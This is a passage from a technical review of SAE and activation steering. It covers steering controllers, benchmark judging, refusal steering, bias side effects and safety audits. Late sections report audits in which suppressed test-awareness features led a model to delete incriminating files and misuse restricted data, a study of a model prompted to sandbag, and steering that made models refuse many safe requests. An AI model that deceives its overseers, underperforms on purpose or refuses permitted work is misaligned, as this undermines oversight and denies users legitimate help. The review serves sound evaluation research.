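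Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) adds a memory. It first expresses the projection in standard deviations from its usual value, $\hat s_t=(u\cdot h_t-\mu)/\sigma$, and then computes how far this falls short of a set level $s^*$:

$$e_t=s^*-\hat s_t,\qquad \bar e_t=(1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1}+\beta e_t$$

The average $\bar e_t$ gives recent tokens the most weight. The current shortfall and this average together set the probability of steering:

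$$p_t=\mathrm{clip}\big(p_0+\kappa_pe_t+\kappa_i\bar e_t;\,0,1\big)$$

The clip keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the researchers tune $p_0$ to meet the budget.

They used $\kappa_p=1$, $\kappa_i=0.2$ and $\beta=0.2$, so the memory has a modest influence. If the text stays 0.3 standard deviations below the target level, the two terms eventually add 0.36 to the probability of steering. If the text alternates between 0.3 below and 0.3 above, the two terms add 0.31 when it is below.

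### When the feedback is stable

A rule that responds to its own effects could overshoot and oscillate. To study this, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that steering one token changes the projection at the next by a fixed average amount $g$:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\phi\hat s_t+(1-\phi)b+g\,m_t+\eta_t$$

Here φ is the share of the current value that carries over, $b$ is the level without steering and $\eta_t$ is noise. Let $a=\phi-g\kappa_p$. The loop is stable if $a$ is at least 0 but below 1, and if the memory term is not too strong:

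$$g\kappa_i<(1+a)\Big(\frac2\beta-1\Big)$$

Suppose φ is 0.6 and $g$ is 0.3. Then $a$ is 0.3 and $g\kappa_i$ is 0.06, far below the limit of 11.7, so the loop is stable. Its average shortfall settles at

$$e_{\text{ss}}=\frac{(1-\phi)(s^*-b)-g\,p_0}{1-\phi+g(\kappa_p+\kappa_i)}$$

With $s^*=0.75$ and both $b$ and $p_0$ equal to zero, the memory term reduces the shortfall from 0.43 to 0.39.

The proof applies only while $p_t$ stays strictly between 0 and 1. With $\kappa_p=1$, this requires $\hat s_t$ to fall in an interval about one standard deviation wide. If $\hat s_t$ is roughly normal, at most about 40% of tokens can meet this condition, and the rule acts as an on/off switch for the rest.

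The fixed response $g$ is also a rough approximation. The program measures and steers at the same layer, so one push can affect the next measurement only by changing the chosen token. The effect may be zero in most cases, with an occasional jump when the token changes. The condition is a useful check on the settings, but it doesn't guarantee stable text.

### Results at equal budgets

Eshraghi and colleagues tested three goals, reducing toxicity and adding fear or sadness, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In all six combinations, CFP and CLABS changed the text more than rules that steered random tokens or tokens where the model was uncertain. At the smallest budgets, they had two to three times the effect of those rules. When CLABS steered about half of the tokens, it achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect for fear and sadness. The actual share of steered tokens stayed within four percentage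 points of the budget.

The next table comes from Gemma's answers to ordinary instructions while the program steered it away from toxicity. A win means that GPT-5 mini chose the steered answer over the unsteered one.

| Rule | Perplexity at budgets of 20%, 50%, 80% | Wins at budgets of 20%, 50%, 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.6, 30.2, 39.9 | 51.0%, 50.1%, 43.5% |
| Most uncertain tokens | 24.8, 28.1, 36.2 | 58.6%, 54.0%, 47.1% |
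| CFP | 23.1, 24.5, 27.8 | 53.0%, 57.1%, 52.2% |
| CLABS | 22.8, 23.9, 26.5 | 52.5%, 56.2%, 51.0% |

Unsteered answers had a perplexity of 23.0, and steering every token raised it to 41.2. Choosing tokens by their projection clearly preserved fluency better than choosing them at random. The evidence for memory is weaker because CLABS had slightly lower perplexity than CFP but slightly fewer wins, and both differences were within the reported variation. However, CLABS had the larger effect at tight budgets. In a separate test with shorter answers, the full controller reduced toxicity more than either of its terms alone.

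However, the same number of edits can move the activations by different amounts. After each edit, the program restored the activation's original length and limited its projection on $v$ to between 0 and 40. Ignoring the change in length, adding fear with a strength of 30 moves a projection of 5 to 35, but a projection of 30 only to 40. CFP and CLABS pick tokens with low projections, so they can move the activations further per edit. The results therefore support these rules as complete methods, but they don't show how much timing contributes. To measure that, the comparison would also have to equalise the distance moved or the total KL divergence.

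### Choosing a feature at each token

Timing rules still use one direction throughout the answer. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a small network to select one feature at each generated token. The network takes the residual stream as input, and the program adds the selected feature's decoder direction. Training rewards selections that lead to a correct answer or, on safety tests, a refusal. The network can select only from a small starting set of features and those already active in that answer, so it has more options as the text continues.

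In Gemma 2 2B, this intervention raised accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 52.1% to 55.4%, and on GSM8K mathematics problems from 54.6% to 55.7%. Most of the MMLU gain came from the model giving more answers in a valid format. In a separate comparison, restricting the output to the four permitted letters gave 55.2% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for the trained network.

On HarmBench, the network raised the refusal rate from 41.5% to 49.1%, but steering with random features gave 45.4%, and always choosing the most active feature gave 48.0%. The unsteered rate also had a standard deviation of nine points across three runs. The network's advantage was clearer on ambiguous questions about social bias, where it raised the score from 60.2% to 65.9%, while random features lowered it to 58.4%.

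Cho and colleagues also looked for branch points, where the same preceding text leads to a right or wrong answer depending on which feature is chosen next. They compared networks trained for layers 10 and 20 on GSM8K. In a restaurant problem, a layer 10 feature for mathematical notation worked better than a layer 20 feature for food and dining. But a feature labelled "emotional relationships" led to a correct speed calculation, while "mathematical notation" failed on some arithmetic. They conclude that labels have limited value for predicting the outcome.

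A branch point is a token where the choice of feature decides whether the answer is correct, but it doesn't show that the feature's meaning mattered. Du and colleagues found that when two tokens are nearly tied, even a rounding error can change which one is chosen and, with it, the final answer. The comparison between layers 10 and 20 also changes where the edit is made as well as which feature is used. A stronger test would return to each branch point, try many random features at the same layer with the same KL divergence, and count how many also lead to the right answer.

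## What steering achieves and what it damages in finished text

KL divergence and the other distances measure intended and unintended changes together, so checking whether steering had the intended effect requires reading the answers. Most studies use another language model to do this.

### How a judge scores an answer

Many steering studies use AXBENCH's ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The judging model is GPT-4o-mini, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

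$$\text{overall}=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

As any rating approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and the overall score goes to zero. *Steering LLMs?*, a reply to AXBENCH from May 2026, includes these rated answers:

| Feature label | Steered answer | $c$, $i$, $f$ | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Recommends sights in Beijing to someone who asked about Montgomery, Alabama | 2, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
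| Poster | Reviews a symphony concert as if the orchestra performed posters | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Alcohol | Translates "good evening" into French, then advises drinking responsibly | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |

Scoring answers by the ordinary average of their ratings would favor leaving the model unsteered. A perfect unsteered answer that never mentions the concept has ratings of 0, 2 and 2. These average 1.33, more than the China and poster answers, but the harmonic mean of 0, 2 and 2 is zero.

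The lowest possible score above zero is 1, when all three ratings are 1, and the highest is 2. If a method averages 0.2 over many answers, between 80% and 90% of those answers got a zero on at least one rating.

### What AXBENCH found

AXBENCH tested steering at two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It used 500 concepts per layer, taken from the automatically written labels of SAE features. For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions at a range of strengths. AXBENCH used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to compute the score. The supervised methods also had training examples for each concept, written by a language model.

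| Method | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns an edit to the activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned steering direction) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the training examples | 0.157 |

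At most 17% of answers steered with SAE features scored above zero, compared with at least 45% of prompted answers. Difference of means also did poorly, so the SAE is not the only problem. ReFT-r1, which learns the steering direction from examples, more than doubled the score, even though it also adds just one vector.

The test puts SAE features at a disadvantage because the SAE method relies on each feature's automatic label, whereas a prompt includes the concept in words and the supervised methods learn it from examples. If the label is wrong, the judge scores the text for the wrong concept, and the feature gets zero even if it steers the text strongly and consistently.

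### The reply: better labels for fewer features

*Steering LLMs?* replaces the automatic labels with ones that people had already written. Users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, the method computes the share of tokens in a post on which the feature is active, and predicts the tag if that share is above a threshold. It scores the match between feature and tag with

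$$F=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+w\,FP+FN},\qquad w=\frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $TP$ is the number of tagged posts that the feature picks out, $FN$ the number it misses, and $FP$ the number of untagged posts it picks out by mistake. The tag's share of all posts is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is fixed at 0.001.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature picks out 60 of them along with 10 others. Then $w$ is about 10, so each false alarm counts ten times, and the score is 0.46 instead of the 0.71 it would be without the weighting. The heavy penalty favours high thresholds, which select posts that mention the topic repeatedly. This matters because users often leave out tags for topics that a post mentions only briefly.

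The method discards tags with too few posts and features with very low output scores, then keeps the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. The researchers applied it to 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking and law, at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. On several forums, the features scored about the same overall as LoRA did in AXBENCH. They still scored below prompting, although most of the gap in the concept rating had closed.

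The comparison with LoRA is weaker than the one with prompting because the LoRA score comes from AXBENCH's own concepts, whereas the new SAE scores come from forum tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AXBENCH's labels, which suggests that the tags are easier concepts. LoRA would probably have scored higher too if the researchers had trained it on the tags. They also report that they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same method.

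### Features or labels?

A low score in AXBENCH could come from a wrong label, a feature that can't steer, or a badly chosen strength. In the reply, the researchers tested the last possibility by choosing a separate strength for each of 100 random features with their original labels. The results were largely consistent with AXBENCH's, so badly chosen strengths are unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

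Features selected by matching tags steered better than random ones, even when both groups kept their original labels. This was true without the filter for output scores, which made only a modest difference. That is surprising because many features that detect a concept fail to produce it. One possible explanation is that both layers are in the middle or late part of the model, where fewer features only detect concepts. Another is that only very specific features pass such a strict matching test.

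Labels matter too, as the smaller gap in the concept rating suggests, but labelled examples alone are not enough. When AXBENCH used them to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the method scored 0.157, no better than the automatic labels. The results probably differ because AXBENCH fixed the concepts in advance, while the reply kept only the tags for which it had found a good match. A large dictionary seems to contain many features that do what an accurate label says, but someone who needs a particular concept may still find no good feature for it.

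The new method also needs labelled data, whereas part of the original appeal of SAEs was finding steering directions without it. But one tagged collection covers many topics, so this takes less work than collecting examples for every concept. The researchers call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a feature means than for controlling a model in production.

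### Judge errors and lucky strengths

Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, a single mistaken 0 from the judge makes the whole score 0. Steered towards ornithology, the model described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches, and the judge gave this a concept rating of 0. The answer had ratings of 1 for fluency and for the instruction, so a concept rating of 1 would have raised its overall score from 0 to 1. The judge also gave concept ratings of 0 to an answer with a Spanish code comment under the label "Spain", and to a drawing of a house made from the word "hypertrophy" under the label "training".

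Errors like these could put steering at a disadvantage, because a prompted model usually names the concept outright, while a steered one may only write about something close to it, such as a horse for "cavalry". In a small trial, Danish students tended to give some higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini did. There was no clear sign that GPT-4o-mini favours one method as a judge, but a trial this small could easily miss such a bias. Judges also make the opposite mistake, as when one counted "cold" and "sad" as expressions of evil.

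Using the same answers to choose the steering strength and to compute the final score inflates that score. Suppose a feature works equally well at all of 20 strengths, and the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.7. With 20 independent answers per strength, each average has a standard error of 0.16, and the highest of the 20 averages will be about 0.29 too high, which is more than the average score for SAE features in AXBENCH. If every strength uses the same instructions, the averages vary together and the error is smaller.

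AXBENCH avoids the problem by splitting its instructions in half. The reply uses cross-validation, choosing the strength on three quarters of the answers, scoring the remaining quarter, and repeating this with different splits. It tuned other settings of its method on the benchmark's concept rating but kept layer 17 and four of the forums out of that tuning, so the scores from those are more trustworthy.

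### Refusal and general ability

AXBENCH does not test whether a steered model gets worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, using Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They looked for features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and chose the one that most reliably increased refusals of other harmful requests. They clamped its activation to 10 or 12. The table gives percentages.

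| | Unsteered | Safety prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Steering made the model much more likely to refuse harmful requests, but at the higher setting it also refused two thirds of the safe ones. Its MMLU accuracy fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so refusing too often does not explain the loss. On MMLU, the steered model instead chose option C much more often.

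O'Brien and colleagues found that amplifying a feature unrelated to refusal, one for Western philosophy, could lower benchmark scores even further than refusal steering did. The model's output also included the false claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Refusal steering had the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B, where refusals of unsafe requests rose from 60% to 80% while MMLU fell from 68% to 59% and GSM8K from 79% to 61%.

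The choice of layer may have worsened the results for Phi-3 Mini. The researchers steered after the sixth layer because the SAE's training loss was lowest there, but features in early layers tend to have low output scores and may need stronger steering to have any effect. The researchers did not compare layers, so this is a guess.

Later work found a much smaller loss on MMLU. Cho and colleagues multiplied the strengths of their refusal features in Gemma 2 2B by different factors, in one run of CorrSteer:

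| Factor | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

They conclude that a steering factor of 1 gives targeted safety improvements. At this factor, the MMLU score hardly changed, but the model refused safe requests nine times as often as it did without steering, and the rate of correct refusals rose by only 14 percentage points.

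MMLU also seems to be a poor test of damage. At a factor of 2, the researchers say the model collapsed, and it refused almost nothing, yet it lost only 2.3 points on MMLU. An MMLU answer is a single letter, and CorrSteer starts at the last token of the prompt, so the model processes the question without steering and generates only one token with it. Damage can build up over a longer answer. A fairer comparison with the 2024 results would measure GSM8K at each of these factors, since CorrSteer's GSM8K scores were much less stable even with features selected for that task.

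### Social bias and the usable range

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) studied side effects more broadly. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features, most of them related to social bias or politics, and ran every test with every feature. Accuracy on MMLU and on medical questions changed relatively little at steering factors between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. The range was about the same for all 29 features.

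*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives sample answers with and without steering. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model offered several versions, with both "he" and "she". With a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" at a factor of 5, it used "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At a factor of 12, it wrote about women in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

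Inside the usable range, some features had the effects their labels suggest. Raising the factor for an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers to multiple-choice questions by 50 percentage points, and a left-wing feature reduced that share by 47 points. A feature for multiple perspectives lowered the overall score on BBQ, a test of social bias, by about 3% without reducing accuracy on the test.

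Other results would have been hard to predict from the labels. The gender-bias feature increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9 points. Anthropic points out that a label describes the topic that activates a feature, not whether the feature pushes the model for or against anything. A feature for discussions of bias may simply make gender more prominent in the answer.

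Written instructions can have such side effects too. When Durmus instructed the model to hold particular views on abortion and then asked it about immigration, the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51% depending on the instruction, a wider range than the anti-abortion feature produced. Some of the side effect may therefore reflect how opinions occur together in the model's training text, in which case a cleaner feature direction would not remove that part.

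The bias scores are noisy because they rest on ten sampled answers per question. The study steered the question as well as the answer, which may have changed how the model interpreted the question. It did not compare the features with random directions, though the unrelated features on the list, such as one for Asian food, are a partial substitute.

### Steering against a written instruction

Steering can work better than prompting, the obvious alternative for most practical uses, on some tasks. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to set the output language of three models. In translation, steering produced the right language 92% of the time on average, slightly less often than prompting, and the quality was also slightly lower. In multilingual question answering, steering controlled the language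 better than prompting did. Combining the two gave the best language control and task performance.

Output language may be unusually easy to steer because it affects almost every token in the same way and a model can change it without changing the content. Qualities such as humour or creativity depend more on the content of the answer.

Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, steers a model toward a goal the user types, such as "be funny". It generates contrasting examples, finds features that distinguish them, and sets a value for each feature. In a small test on two Llama models, with ten goals and 30 prompts per goal, Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the goal to the prompt instead generally changed the behaviour at least as much and left coherence intact. Using both changed the behaviour most but still lowered coherence.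 In one failure, a story about a magical forest broke down into repetitions of the word "ideas". On the 70-billion-parameter model, letting a language model choose three features from a list of ten worked better than Auto Steer, so Auto Steer's choice of features was probably part of the problem.

### The side effect ratio

An average score can stay the same while many individual answers change. Cho and colleagues therefore report the side effect ratio (SER), the share of changed answers that became worse. For questions with right and wrong answers, they count

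$$\mathrm{SER}=\frac{N_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}+N_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}}}$$

| Method, on MMLU | Became wrong | Became right | Net gain | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrSteer, one feature per layer | 182 | 697 | 515 | 0.21 |
| Difference of means | 186 | 515 | 329 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,108 | 1,616 | 508 | 0.41 |

CorrSteer and fine-tuning had almost the same net gain, but fine-tuning turned six times as many right answers into wrong ones. On GSM8K, however, the same version of CorrSteer had a worse average SER than fine-tuning (0.74 compared with 0.65), although its versions with fewer features did better than fine-tuning.

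SER depends on the unsteered model's accuracy. Suppose an intervention makes the model guess at random among four options. If the model was already guessing, SER is 0.5. If it used to get 90% of answers right, SER is 0.96, because nearly every change in correctness is from right to wrong. SER is therefore not comparable across benchmarks or across models with different starting accuracy.

The ratio also doesn't show how many answers changed, so it should be reported with the two counts. It excludes answers that change from one wrong option to another. SER covers only the task tested, so a model could have an SER of zero on social-bias questions and still lose its ability to do arithmetic.

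### Steering in safety audits

AI companies have also used feature steering to test their own models before release. Auditors want to know whether some internal concept affects the model's behaviour, so a loss of fluency matters mainly because they could mistake it for such an effect.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes an audit of this kind. The model often wrote that it was being tested, and the researchers wanted to know whether it behaved well for that reason. They selected ten SAE features that might support this awareness, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". They also computed four dense vectors from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real scenario. Then they steered against each vector at every token position.

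The main test consisted of 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model said in over 80% of scenarios that it was being tested, and it misbehaved in none. Steering against any of the 14 vectors made it mention testing significantly less often. With some vectors it also misbehaved, usually in 1% to 5% of scenarios and at most in 8% to 9%. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% without steering.

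As a control, the researchers steered along ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of testing less than the chosen ones did, and never led to misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the misbehaviour depends on the direction of the push, not just its length. However, steering along the chosen features didn't increase misbehaviour in every kind of test. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases, and on a set about financial crime it stayed at zero.

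In a test with 50 longer, multi-turn scenarios, steering with some vectors again increased behaviour that an auditing model flagged as concerning. The strongest effects were well outside the range produced by random features. When the "fake or suspicious content" feature was suppressed, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

The control's random features match the SAE features in length, but the researchers scaled the dense vectors differently, so the control is a weaker comparison for those. Even at equal length, the random features may have disturbed the model less in these scenarios. Anthropic also mentions that steering may have somewhat degraded the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing it, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering.

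The researchers chose the strengths by trial and error for the largest visible effect without significant degradation, and excluded garbled transcripts from the analysis. That is reasonable for testing whether an effect is possible, but it makes its size hard to interpret. Excluding transcripts can also change the measured rate of misbehaviour. If 20 of 100 transcripts are garbled and 8 of the other 80 show misbehaviour, the rate is 10% of readable transcripts but 8% of all runs. A report should give both rates, and a comparison with random directions should include how often each direction garbles the text.

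Anthropic has continued to use SAE features in its audits. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card lists them among its practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used both SAE features and emotion vectors to study misbehaviour. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, objects that the Mythos Preview system card does not report the two together for the episodes that matter most for alignment, which makes it harder to choose between explanations of the results.

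### When random features work almost as well

*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes an experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B was prompted to hide its abilities. Steering with features related to deception, deliberate underperformance or awareness of testing recovered up to about 25% of the lost performance. But the results were mixed, and unrelated features, used as a control, worked nearly as well. This weakens the case that the related features represent the model's intention to hide what it can do. Earlier experiments had already recovered hidden abilities by adding plain noise to a model's weights or activations, so much of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model, whichever features are used.

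A control is not very informative if it damages the model too much. When Cho and colleagues replaced their selected features with the same number of random ones, accuracy on MMLU fell from 55.5% to 6.3%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the score is well below chance, although they describe it as comparable. This suggests that the model mostly failed to give a valid answer. Random features can therefore break the model at these strengths, but the result doesn't show whether random features that disturb the output only as much as the selected ones would also raise the score, for example by making the model more likely to answer with a single letter.

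Cho and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. In another test, they removed all features related to punctuation, code and formatting, and steered only with those for subjects such as medicine and chemistry. Accuracy was 55.1%, which preserves 89% of the original gain. The improvement therefore does not require formatting features. But the remaining features could still help the model answer in the right format, because a feature's label does not determine its effect.
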